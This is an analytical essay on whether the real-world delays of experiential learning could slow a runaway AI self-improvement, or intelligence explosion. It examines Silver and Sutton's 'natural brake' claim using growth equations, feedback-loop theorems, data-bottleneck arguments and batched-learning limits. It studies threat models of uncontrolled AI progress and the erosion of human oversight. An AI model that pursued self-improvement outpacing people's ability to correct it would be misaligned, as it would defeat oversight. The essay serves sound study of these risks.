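# Real-World Time Constraints on Experiential Learning as a Limit on Runaway AI Self-Improvement

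## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

The brake argument is the claim that the time needed to gain physical experience limits how fast AI can improve itself. It comes from a short passage that David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, published in April 2025. A machine that learns by acting in the physical world has to wait for the results of its actions, and some results, such as a patient's recovery, take months or years. Silver and Sutton suggested that this wait might slow AI systems that would otherwise improve themselves very fast, and they counted it as a safety benefit.

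### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error to obtain more of a numerical signal called reward. For example, if a program runs the heating in a house, the program is the agent, and the house, its occupants and the weather are the environment. Every ten minutes the agent takes an action (heater on or heater off), then receives an observation (the thermometer reading) and a reward. Suppose the reward is zero when the room is at 20 degrees and falls by one for each degree above or below that. The agent isn't told which action was right. It keeps an estimate of the reward each action brings in each situation, and after every try it moves that estimate part of the way towards the reward it received. If its estimate for switching the heater on at 17 degrees was −3, the reward was −1, and it moves a tenth of the way each time, the new estimate is −2.8.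 After enough evenings when the room is too cold or too hot, the estimates are good enough to act on.

Real systems are more complicated, mainly because an action also changes later situations, so the agent has to estimate long-run reward and not just the next reward. But the agent in the heating example already faces the delay that matters for the brake argument, because it cannot correct its estimate until the room has warmed up or failed to, and a faster computer does not warm the room any sooner.

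Experiential learning is learning from data that an agent generates by acting in an environment and observing the results. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, instead get most of their knowledge from text that people have already written, which a computer can process as fast as its hardware allows.

### Recursive self-improvement and the intelligence explosion

The fear of runaway AI self-improvement, which such a limit would ease, is about sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He thought the first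 such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good also expected the machine to learn from experience, by positive and negative reinforcement, and thought teaching it would resemble teaching a child. He expected its human builders to need experiments as well as theory. But when he describes the explosion, he treats the step from one machine to the next as only a matter of design, which he counts as thinking. He doesn't estimate how long each new machine would have to spend learning or testing, and the brake argument addresses that omission.

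Recursive self-improvement is the current term for a process in which AI helps make better AI, which then contributes more. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, credits the term to a 2001 text by Eliezer Yudkowsky and uses it very broadly, to include cases where people still do almost all of the work, cases where AI does all of it, and gains that quickly fizzle out. AI companies often mean something narrower. Anthropic's 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* uses the term for an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, a point the company said it had not reached. The broad sense is better for judging the brake argument, since a brake would act on a half-automated process as well as on a fully automated one.

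Recursive self-improvement could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which capabilities grow rapidly as each gain speeds up the next. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the two, treating recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, the explosion as the process it drives, and the "singularity" as the hypothetical end state. A survey of the field, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), adds that a system that can improve itself recursively can't necessarily do so without limit.

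Explosive progress differs from ordinary fast progress in that its growth rate increases. Exponential growth has a constant rate, but if better AI speeds up AI research, the rate may rise as capability rises. In a mathematical model of this kind, capability can reach infinity at a finite date. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes this possibility but notes that in finite natural systems, frictions usually slow growth long before any such date and bend the curve into an S. Nobody knows at what point frictions would begin to slow automated AI research, but one possible friction is the time it takes to gain experience in the physical world.

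### "Welcome to the Era of Experience"

Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, the DeepMind programs that beat the best human players at Go and learned chess by playing against themselves. Sutton is a Turing Award winner who supervised Silver's doctorate, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*. Their joint text is a preprint of a chapter for an MIT Press book, *Designing an Intelligence*. Crouse (2025) summarised it in the trade press on 24 April 2025, in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*. Both men have a stake in the text being right. Silver has since left DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, according to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026), and Sutton has cofounded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience, as Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes.

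Silver and Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that imitating people is yielding less and less progress in AI. They say developers have used, or will soon use, most of the high-quality human data that could still improve a strong system. New theorems and technologies are also, by definition, absent from what people have already written. Further progress therefore needs data that improves as the agent does, and the agent's own experience can provide it. Physics World, covering a later talk by Silver, compared the old approach to a student cramming for an exam and the new one to a baby exploring its world.

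Their main evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that human mathematicians had written over many years, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error against a program that checks proofs. This illustrates how experience can exceed human data by a factor of a thousand, but it fits the brake argument poorly, because a proof checker runs at computer speed and no step has to wait for the physical world.

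Silver and Sutton expect experiential agents to differ from the chatbots of early 2025 in four ways. One is that their experience will come in long streams. A chatbot carries little or nothing from one conversation to the next, whereas a health agent connected to a user's wearable devices could track sleep and activity for many months and adjust its advice according to the results. Such an agent can also accept a short-term loss for a later gain, which a system that optimises only its next reply cannot do.

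Their actions and observations will also be grounded, meaning that the agents interact with their environment directly and not only through dialogue with people. Much of this interaction is digital, such as running code, calling other software, or using a computer through the same screen a person uses. But Silver and Sutton also mention agents that read environmental sensors, point a telescope or move a robotic arm in a laboratory.

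Grounded rewards are the next difference, and probably the one that matters most for speed. Developers commonly train language models on human judgements of an answer before anyone has acted on it. For example, an expert reads a cake recipe and says whether it looks good. A grounded reward comes from the consequences of acting on the answer, such as whether people who ate the cake found it tasty. Silver and Sutton argue that prejudgement limits performance, because an agent cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. Grounded rewards remove that limit, but the agent has to wait until someone has baked the cake and people have eaten it. The wait is far longer in some of their other examples. An agent that helps a user learn Spanish could be rewarded based on exam results, and an agent working against global warming could be rewarded based on measured carbon dioxide levels.

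Silver and Sutton also want agents to plan from experience, using a world model, which is a learned model that predicts what an agent's actions will cause. A health agent might predict how joining a gym would affect a user's heart rate, compare that with the predicted effect of a podcast, and recommend whichever looks better. The agent keeps correcting the model as real results arrive. To argue that agents need these results, Silver and Sutton imagine agents trained on the thinking of earlier periods. An agent trained to reason like people of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained to reason like people of 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People moved between these ways of thinking by making hypotheses and running experiments, and Silver and Sutton think an agent cut off from the world would keep repeating what its makers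 already believed.

### The brake passage

The claim appears near the end of the preprint, in a section on consequences. Silver and Sutton begin with benefits and then turn to dangers: automation may displace jobs, agents that pursue long-term goals on their own for long periods give people fewer opportunities to step in, and systems that move away from human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. They explicitly accept that experiential learning will increase certain safety risks.

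They set three possible safety benefits against this. First, an experiential agent can notice changes in its surroundings, including signs that its behaviour is upsetting people, and adapt. Second, people can often correct a faulty reward function gradually through trial and error. The third benefit, which takes up three sentences in eight pages of text, is that progress that relies on physical experience is limited by the time it takes to act in the real world and observe the results. A new drug, for example, still needs trials that nobody can finish overnight, even if AI helps to design it. They conclude, "This may provide a natural brake on the pace of potential AI self-improvement."

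Silver and Sutton state the time constraint without qualification, but they apply it only to progress that relies on physical experience, and they do not estimate how much of AI progress that is. They are more tentative about self-improvement, saying that the constraint "may" act as a brake on "potential" self-improvement, which means slowing it but not necessarily stopping it. They offer no model or figure to support the passage and do not return to it in their closing remarks. The passage is also in slight tension with the start of the same section, where they predict that agents running their own experiments could produce new drugs and materials "at an unprecedented pace". Both can be true, since drug development could become much faster than it is now and still have to wait for trials, but then the brake is much weaker than the drug example suggests.

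Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, restates the claim less carefully in its commentary *Era of Experience*. It calls the fact that learning from experience takes time "a natural constraint", leaving out the words "may" and "physical". Leaving out "physical" changes the claim, because AlphaProof also learned from experience, but not in the physical world.

### Feedback delay and throughput

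The drug example involves two quantities, feedback delay and throughput. Feedback delay is the time between an action and observing its consequence. Throughput is the total experience all agents gather per unit of time.

Suppose a trial measures how patients are doing one year after they start a treatment. With ten patients, the feedback delay is a year and the throughput is ten results a year. With ten thousand patients, the throughput is a thousand times higher, but the delay is still a year. The larger trial gives a much more precise answer because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of patients, in this case by a factor of about 32.

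If *n* agents each wait a time *d* for a result and then start again, together they collect *n*/*d* results per unit of time. But if each trial's design depends on the result of the previous one, *k* rounds take at least *k* × *d*, however large *n* is. Five successive versions of the drug, each based on the last trial, need five years whether each round has ten patients or ten thousand. More money can fairly easily increase the number of results per year, but it shortens the delay only when someone finds an earlier sign of the same outcome.

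### Three premises

Spelled out, the brake argument needs three premises:

1. Physical experience takes a minimum amount of time that more computing power cannot remove.
2. AI self-improvement depends on physical experience.
3. The slower pace that results leaves people room to notice what is going wrong and correct it.

Silver and Sutton state only the premise about time outright. They call the wait a brake on self-improvement, which implies that self-improvement depends on physical experience. They also list this brake among the safety benefits, which implies that it leaves room for correction.

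It is hard to dispute that physical experience takes time, but the amount varies widely. A robot learning to grasp a cup gets feedback within seconds, while some effects of a drug appear only after decades. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of robots that improve through their own experience, also lists safety, expense, hardware changes and the need to reset the scene after each attempt as constraints. Most of these reduce throughput, so a developer with enough money can compensate by running more robots, but a long feedback delay is harder to overcome.

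The premise that self-improvement depends on physical experience looks like the weakest part of the argument. Silver and Sutton's thought experiment about spirits and Newton supports it, as does the "big world hypothesis" of Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital summarises this hypothesis as the view that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep updating its approximations. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* also describes a theoretical result by Hector Zenil, which holds that language models trained on their own output cannot improve without bound unless they build symbolic models or keep receiving an outside signal. But an outside signal need not be physical or slow. Anthropic in effect accepts the premise about time and rejects the one about dependence. In its scenario of full recursive self-improvement, the pace of AI development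 depends on the availability of computing power and the discovery of more efficient methods, while establishing drug safety and holding elections take as long as they do now. The physical world would then delay many of the benefits of advanced AI, but not the development of the AI itself.

A slower pace would be worth having because it would leave room for correction. Ord argues that recursive self-improvement would probably speed up the development of capabilities relative to safety research and public understanding, and that bigger jumps between models would take away society's chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems. Slower progress would ease both problems if people used the extra time and could still intervene. Silver and Sutton give some reason to doubt the second condition, because they expect the long autonomous operation that produces slow physical experience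 to also give people fewer chances to step in.

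## Does a slow feedback loop prevent runaway growth?

If AI self-improvement depends on physical experience, every round includes a wait that more computing power cannot shorten. Capability then can't reach infinity at a finite date, but it can still grow extremely fast. A minimum wait of one week per round allows much faster growth than a minimum of ten years, although both rule out the infinite case.

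### The standard growth model

Economists and AI forecasters commonly describe self-improvement with one equation, in which *A* is the AI's capability and the left-hand side is the rate at which it improves:

d*A*/d*t* = *kAʳ*

The constant *k* sets the overall speed, and the exponent *r* measures how strongly capability affects the rate of further progress. If *r* is 0, a better AI improves no faster than a worse one, and growth is linear. If *r* is 1, doubling capability doubles the rate of improvement, which gives exponential growth with a constant doubling time. If *r* is above 1, doubling capability more than doubles the rate, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

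For example, let *r* = 2 and *k* = 1, start at *A* = 1, and count time in years. Capability takes half a year to go from 1 to 2, a quarter of a year to go from 2 to 4, and an eighth to go from 4 to 8. Since ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1, infinitely many doublings fit into one year, and capability is infinite at the end of it. The same thing happens for any *r* above 1, because each doubling then takes a fixed fraction (1/2ʳ⁻¹) of the time the last one took, and a series like that has a finite sum. If capability starts at *A*₀, the date is

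*t* = 1 / ((*r* − 1) × *k* × *A*₀ʳ⁻¹)

Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects capability to actually become infinite. The equation is useful if it fits a long stretch of growth before some limit sets in.

Economists usually calculate *r* from λ, which measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time, and β, which measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, doubling the software's efficiency, *A*, doubles the number of AI researchers that can run on the same chips. The exponent is then *r* = 1 + λ − β, and a singularity requires λ to be larger than β. Because *A* measures the software's efficiency and not its intelligence, Ord thinks "labour explosion" would be a more accurate name for what these models describe.

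*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) takes λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from a September 2026 working paper by Chan and colleagues, which makes *r*, the ratio of λ to β, about 1.39. If capability starts growing at a rate equivalent to doubling every four and a half months, it reaches infinity after about 17 months. Li and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not a forecast, and the inputs are very uncertain. One estimate in the working paper gives a 90% probability that *r* is between 0.73 and 2.09, and there is no singularity if *r* is below 1.

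### Improvement in discrete loops

In the equation, each small gain in capability immediately starts producing further gains. Ord points out that real self-improvement comes in steps, because a better design contributes nothing until someone has built it and put it to work. He compares this to audio feedback between a microphone and its speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps. Those steps are too short to hear, and a continuous equation describes them well enough, but the steps in AI development can last months or years.

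Ord calls the time one trip round the loop takes the generation time, borrowing the term from the study of populations and epidemics. Let *Aₙ* be capability after *n* loops and *Tₙ* the length of the *n*th loop. His theorem is that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite number (Σ*Tₙ* < ∞).
2. Capability grows without bound as the loops continue (*Aₙ* → ∞).

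To prove this, first suppose the generation times add up to infinity. Then only finitely many loops finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability on that date is finite. If capability has an upper bound, no number of loops can raise it past that bound. A singularity therefore requires both a finite sum of generation times and unbounded capability. Conversely, suppose both conditions hold, and let *t*∞ be the sum of the generation times. Every loop finishes before *t*∞, and for any given level, some loop raises capability past it, so capability passes every level before *t*∞.

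If every loop takes at least some fixed minimum time, infinitely many loops can't fit into a finite period, so a singularity is impossible however much each loop adds. The feedback delay in the brake argument would set such a minimum if every round of self-improvement had to wait for a physical result.

Even without a floor, the generation time has to shrink quickly enough for a singularity to occur. If the *n*th loop takes 1/*n* years, the loops become arbitrarily short, but their total duration is infinite. If it takes 1/*n*¹·⁰¹ years, the total is finite. Ord uses these two sequences to show how sharp the boundary is. With the first, there is no singularity even if each loop multiplies capability by 2 to the power *A*, whereas the second produces one even if the *n*th loop adds only 1/*n* to capability.

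If the first loop takes a year and capability starts at 1, capability in the process without a singularity reaches a 620-digit number after 25 months. In the process with a singularity, capability takes more than sixty years to reach 100 and becomes infinite after about a century. We can therefore infer very little about how dangerous a process's first few decades would be from whether it has a singularity.

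Li and colleagues prove a similar result for a continuous flow of ideas. In their model, a new idea strengthens the AI workforce only after a deployment time *D*. The size of the workforce during any period of length *D* therefore depends on capability in the previous period, which is already settled and finite. Capability is still finite at the end of the period, and the same reasoning applies to the next one. This rules out a singularity for any delay, however short, but the logarithm of capability still doubles at regular intervals. With λ and β as above and a delay of three months, the interval is about 6.4 months in the long run. A thousandfold improvement would become a millionfold improvement 6.4 months later, and a trillionfold one 6.4 months after that. The interval is proportional to the delay, so with a delay of one year it would be a little over two years.

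### How fast is growth with a floor?

Ord takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI taking over the work of making computers faster. In the example, the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Together the doublings take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, so speed becomes infinite at the end of year 4.

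Now add a floor. If no doubling can take less than six months, the process is the same until halfway through year 4, and from then on it settles at two doublings a year. If the floor is one week, the acceleration goes on for longer and the process settles at 52 doublings a year. Starting from a speed of 1:

| End of year | No floor | Floor of six months | Floor of one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
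| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | infinite | 16 | 256 |
| 5 | – | 64 | about 10¹⁸ |

With the six-month floor, speed grows fourfold a year, which is fast but slow enough for people to follow. With the one-week floor, it grows more than a quadrillionfold a year, and some other limit would surely stop it within months. The theorem rules out a singularity but not growth at this rate, although the two are the same for practical purposes.

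Ord expects a real intelligence explosion to go through phases like these. At first human researchers drive progress, and growth is exponential at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential. This phase ends when the generation time reaches its floor. If each loop still multiplies capability by the same factor, which Ord finds quite plausible, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate. If each loop adds a fixed amount instead, growth is only linear. Eventually growth levels off as capability approaches a ceiling. A physical wait would end the accelerating phase early, which would hold later growth to a lower rate.

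The gain per loop need not be a constant factor, though. Suppose each loop takes exactly one year and adds *A*² to capability. Starting from 2, capability goes to 2 + 4 = 6 after one year, 6 + 36 = 42 after two, and 42 + 1,764 = 1,806 after three. It passes three million after four years and ten trillion after five, with the number of digits roughly doubling each year. The continuous equation with the same feedback (*r* = 2, *k* = 1) reaches infinity after six months. The one-year loop therefore makes a large difference in the short run, but it delays runaway growth by only about three years.

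This example also shows why Ord insists on measuring generation time rather than doubling time, and why he wants AI companies to report generation time. Capability doubles on average about every seven and a half months in the first year and every 34 days in the fourth. The doubling time approaches zero while the loop still takes a year. For the same reason, rising growth rates are poor evidence of a coming singularity. If capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on indefinitely, it would still be finite on every date.

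These numbers also depend on the scale. Chess ratings, for example, are roughly the logarithm of a player's odds of winning, so the same progress can be linear in rating points and exponential in odds. Ord shows that switching between a quantity and its logarithm can turn exponential growth into linear growth but cannot create or remove a singularity. A figure like 1,806 therefore doesn't mean that the AI is 903 times as clever as it was. The example still shows that a fixed loop length doesn't limit the growth rate if each loop achieves more than the last.

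For the gain from each loop to grow with *A*², an AI that is ten times as capable has to get a hundred times as much out of the same year. Trammell, an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, gives a reason to doubt this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He objects that in the standard models, enough researchers can make technology advance at any speed. He gives the example of engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. However many engineers join the team, they won't have succeeded ten minutes later, because they have to identify improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

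Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort a field can usefully absorb at once. The ceiling rises as tools for dividing and coordinating the work improve. If it rises as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the usual results hold. If it rises more slowly than the supply but faster than the technology as a whole, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate forever. Nobody has good measurements of how fast the ceiling rises, but Trammell still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion.

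His ceiling seems especially relevant to physical experience. During a year-long trial, a million AI researchers can prepare for every result it might have, but eventually more preparation adds little until the result arrives. If so, a slow loop both limits the number of rounds per year and weakens the growth in what each round achieves. The *A*² example would then understate how much a slow loop limits growth, and constant or shrinking gains would be more likely.

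### Fast loops beside slow ones

AI improvement involves several feedback loops, not just the single loop assumed so far, and Ord gives a very wide range for their lengths. Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, takes decades. Designing better pretraining (the main stage of training a language model, which uses huge amounts of text) takes months. Redesigning a scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and instructions, can take seconds.

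A delay in one feedback loop does not slow another loop that doesn't need its results. Li and colleagues warn that their proof does not cover systems with an additional, instantaneous feedback channel. This seriously limits the brake argument, which works only if every fast loop either depends on slow feedback from the physical world or runs out of improvements on its own.

Ord thinks the shortest loops would probably stop producing gains. An agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold may improve somewhat, but the model inside stays the same, and the scaffold is a small part of what makes an AI good at research. Further progress would require returning to slower loops, such as training a new model. He also expects each kind of loop to have some minimum length, but a minimum of days or weeks would not be reassuring, as the table above illustrates. Ord adds that progress could be dangerous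 without accelerating. If automation simply made AI research ten times as fast as it would be with human researchers, society would face a decade of progress every year.

Training a new model is the best-studied case of a loop with a real delay. In a rough note, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought estimated how much this delay would slow progress once AI does all AI research. At the time, training a leading model took about three months. If training time is ignored, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Including training time raises this to six, because developers have to use some of the efficiency gains to shorten training. A twofold gain lets them train an equally capable model in half the time instead of a better model in the same time.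 On these estimates, progress still accelerates, but takes about 20% longer to do so.

A simple spreadsheet model in the same note gives a bigger effect. In this model, AI takes over the research suddenly, while training runs still last 100 days. With typical settings, capability reaches infinity after 16 months instead of five. If runs start at 30 days, it takes ten months. The 20% figure is smaller because it is based on the assumption that developers have already been shortening their training runs for years when AI takes over. Which estimate is more accurate depends on how gradually AI automates the research.

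The singularity still occurs in both versions, and Ord's theorem explains why. Training time in these models has no minimum and falls as software improves, so the generation times can still have a finite sum. Training is computation, so developers can trade efficiency for speed, at least if they can spread the work over enough chips, as Forethought assumes. They can't speed up a patient's recovery or a crop's growth in the same way. Forethought's result is therefore good evidence that a three-month delay *inside a data centre* does little to slow runaway growth, but it does not extend to physical delays of the same length.

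### The cost of data and hardware

The brake argument has an older relative that concerns cost instead of time. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, replied to *Superintelligence* (2014), the book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a self-improving AI could take control of the world. Bostrom describes the speed of self-improvement with the equation

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*

where *I* is the system's intelligence, *O* is the effort that goes into improving it, and *R* is "recalcitrance", its resistance to improvement. If a smarter system contributes proportionally more effort and *R* stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall notes that *R* might rise too. If effort and resistance both rise in proportion to intelligence, their ratio settles at a constant, growth is linear, and there is no explosion.

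To show why resistance might rise, Benthall looks at prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. An ideal predictor starts with some prior beliefs, observes data, and updates the beliefs by the rules of probability. It can improve in four ways:

- It can calculate more accurately, but never better than perfectly.
- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can start from better prior beliefs, but without data it has no way of knowing which beliefs are better.
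- It can get better data. This has no obvious limit, but the system has to interact with whatever it is trying to predict, so it can't do it by thinking alone.

Benthall concludes that lasting improvement depends on hardware and data from outside the system. If these get harder to find or more expensive as the system advances, further improvement becomes harder, which curbs the explosion. He calls this "not a decisive argument", but still thinks people worried about AI should focus on other things, such as policy on data and computing hardware.

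Benthall's point about data is close to the one Silver and Sutton make about experience. But rising resistance doesn't necessarily lead to linear growth. The standard growth model already includes rising difficulty, as β, and can still produce a singularity if difficulty doesn't rise too steeply. Linear growth means *r* = 0, which requires β = 1 + λ. With the λ of 1.40 that Li and colleagues use, β would have to be 2.40, more than twice their figure of 1.01. Improvement may get harder, as Benthall argues, but it would have to get harder much faster than these estimates suggest for growth to be linear.

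Another reply is that a growing economy can pay rising research costs. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors at once. Advances in one sector help the others, and higher economic output pays for more research in all of them. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. This is a reasonable answer to the argument that research becomes too expensive, but it doesn't address the argument that each generation of AI must wait for real-world feedback, because a simulation that reaches a singularity cannot contain a fixed minimum generation time.

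The most direct reply on data is Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). Forethought observes that better software partly means needing less data for the same capability, so forecasts based on software progress do not require an ever-growing supply of data. It accepts that once AI passes the best humans, developers can no longer draw on human experts and their work for better training data, and AI will have to construct that data itself. But this handicap would slow every later step by about the same factor. If the step from human-level to somewhat superhuman AI would have taken four months and the next step one month, the handicap might stretch them to six months and one and a half, leaving the second still four times as fast as the first. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the whole explosion, though it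 concedes that a shortage of computing power could prevent one.

This reply works if lack of data lengthens every step by the same *percentage*. If Forethought's example continues, with each step taking a quarter as long as the one before, all the steps together take 5⅓ months without the delay and 8 months with it. But if each step instead includes a three-month physical experiment that no advance in software can shorten, the steps take 7 months, 4 months, 3¼ months and so on. They still get shorter, but they level off at three months, so their total time grows without limit. Growth would continue at almost four steps a year, each as large as the jump from human-level to superhuman AI. With a five-year experiment in every step, such a jump would happen roughly every five years.

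## Can many agents learning in parallel make up for slow experience?

Extra agents allow more experiments to run at once but do not shorten the wait for each result, so they save time only by reducing how many experiments must run one after another. Suppose a learner needs results from a million patients, and each result takes six months. Treating the patients one at a time would take 500,000 years. They could all be treated at once in six months, but then no patient's treatment could be based on another's result. Useful learning usually requires several rounds, with many patients in each. With enough agents, the time it takes depends on how many rounds are needed.

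### Choosing between fixed options

Statisticians study this question with bandit problems. In a medical version, a doctor has *K* treatments with unknown average benefits and *T* patients to treat. The doctor's regret is the total benefit patients lose by not all getting the best treatment. If each result arrives before the next patient does, a good strategy keeps regret to about √(*KT*) even in the worst case.

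In a batched bandit problem, results arrive only at the end of each of *M* rounds. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, solved this for two treatments, with clinical trials as their main example. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the answer to any number of treatments. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the lowest worst-case regret is

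√*K* × *T*ˣ, where *x* = 1 / (2 − 2¹⁻ᴹ)

For a million patients, the first few rounds make most of the difference:

| Rounds (*M*) | *x* | *T*ˣ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 4/7 | about 2,700 |
| 4 | 8/15 | about 1,600 |
| 5 | 16/31 | about 1,250 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1/2 | about 1,000 |

The number of rounds needed to match the one-at-a-time result grows only as log log *T*, where *T* is the number of patients, and Gao and colleagues prove that no learner can match it with fewer. In base 2, log log *T* is about 4.3 for a million patients and 5.3 for a trillion, so squaring the number of patients adds one round.

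To achieve this, the doctor has to make each round much larger than the last. With two treatments and three rounds, the first round covers about 2,700 patients, the second brings the total to about 139,000, and the third covers everyone else. After each round, the doctor drops any treatment that has done clearly worse. A treatment that survives a large round must be nearly as good as the best one, so giving it to many more patients does little harm. Perchet and colleagues also simulated their strategies on data from a clinical trial and found that the strategies did well with very few rounds.

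If five rounds are enough and each takes six months, learning takes two and a half years instead of 500,000. This reduction comes entirely from running trials in parallel, but a billion more agents would not shorten the time any further. The doctor could stop after three rounds and finish in eighteen months, but with roughly twice the regret.

These figures depend on a fairly lenient standard, the worst case over all possible gaps between treatments. When one treatment is clearly better, a doctor who sees every result immediately can keep regret to about log *T*, and the number of rounds needed to match that also grows roughly as log *T*. *The Batch Complexity of Bandit Pure Exploration* (2025) shows a similar result when the aim is to identify the best option rather than protect patients during the trial. The rounds needed then grow with the logarithm of the problem's difficulty, measured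 by the number of samples required. Logarithmic growth is slow, but it is faster than log log *T*.

The log log *T* result also requires a world that stays the same. Qiao and Wu (2026), in *Adversarially Batched Online Learning*, studied several settings in which rewards can change arbitrarily over time, and found that the lowest achievable regret depends on the square root of the sum of the squared round lengths. For a million trials split into five equal rounds, this quantity is about 447,000, the lowest value possible with five rounds. Updating after every trial reduces it to 1,000. A few large rounds therefore work well for learning which of two drugs lowers blood pressure, but could work badly against opponents who keep changing their behaviour.

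### Tasks with many steps

In most reinforcement learning, unlike in bandit problems, an action can determine which situations the agent sees later. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, count how many times a learner has to deploy a new policy (a rule for choosing actions) when it can collect a great deal of data between deployments, as a recommendation service with millions of users does. They prove that in the worst case the number of deployments must still grow roughly in proportion to *H*, the number of steps in the task.

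For example, imagine a treatment with 20 stages and ten options at each stage, where a patient drops out after any wrong choice. A million patients are enough to try every combination of choices for the first six stages, but almost nobody gets much further. The doctor then keeps the six choices that worked and uses a second million patients to solve the next six stages, so 20 stages take four rounds. With a billion patients per round, the doctor solves nine stages at a time and needs three rounds, so a thousand times as many patients saves one round. Finishing in a single round would take 10²⁰ patients. More agents can reduce the number of rounds, but the number of agents needed grows exponentially with the number of stages solved per round.

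*Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) gives nearly matching upper and lower limits on the number of rounds needed for near-optimal regret. With *N* attempts of *H* steps each and *A* possible actions at each step, about *H* + log log *N* rounds are enough, and at least about *H*/log_A *N* + log log *N* are necessary, where log_A is the logarithm to base *A*. The log log *N* term also appears in bandit problems, and the term before it reflects the extra rounds needed to find out what the later stages look like.

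Identical agents need even more deployments. Huang and colleagues show that if every agent in a deployment follows the same rule, with no randomness, the number of deployments needed grows as *d* × *H*, where *d* is the number of features needed to describe the problem. A developer with a million agents should therefore make them behave differently from one another.

All these limits describe the hardest problems of each kind, and real tasks are often easier. Huang and colleagues note that fewer deployments can be enough if agents can start from situations throughout the environment, or reach all of them within a few steps. A robotics team can sometimes arrange varied starting points by giving some robots a half-finished job. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), a survey of learning with few rounds, describes a method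 that explores an environment in 2*H* rounds before anyone has specified a reward. A developer could run those rounds once and then use the data for many goals.

### The critical batch size

Training a neural network also requires steps that must happen in order, however many agents there are. The network improves through many small adjustments, each starting from the result of the one before. At each step, the training program uses a batch of examples to estimate which change would help most, then makes a small change in that direction. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate and allows a larger step. Once the estimate is almost exact, more examples add very little, because the best direction shifts as the network changes.

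McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, express this with a quantity they call the noise scale, which compares the random variation between examples with the signal they share. If the batch size is *B* and the noise scale is *B*ₙ, one step achieves a fraction 1/(1 + *B*ₙ/*B*) of the greatest possible progress. A batch equal to the noise scale achieves half. For a whole training run, this leads to the trade-off

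(*S*/*S*ₘᵢₙ − 1) × (*E*/*E*ₘᵢₙ − 1) = 1

where *S* is the number of steps and *E* the number of examples it takes to reach a given level of performance. *S*ₘᵢₙ is the fewest steps that could reach that level with unlimited examples, and *E*ₘᵢₙ is the fewest examples that could reach it with unlimited steps. With twice the minimum data, training takes twice the minimum number of steps. With 11 times the minimum data, the second bracket is 10, so the first must be 0.1, and training still takes 1.1 times the minimum number of steps. Going from 11 to 101 times the data only reduces this to 1.01.

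The critical batch size is *E*ₘᵢₙ/*S*ₘᵢₙ. Below it, doubling the batch nearly halves the number of steps, and well above it, most of the extra data is wasted. McCandlish and colleagues found values from 20, for a small network that compresses pictures of house numbers, to more than 10 million, for agents playing the video game Dota 2. They expect high values where rewards are rare or delayed, because each attempt is then very noisy. This somewhat weakens the argument that slow experience limits self-improvement, because it suggests that the hardest tasks can benefit from the most agents.

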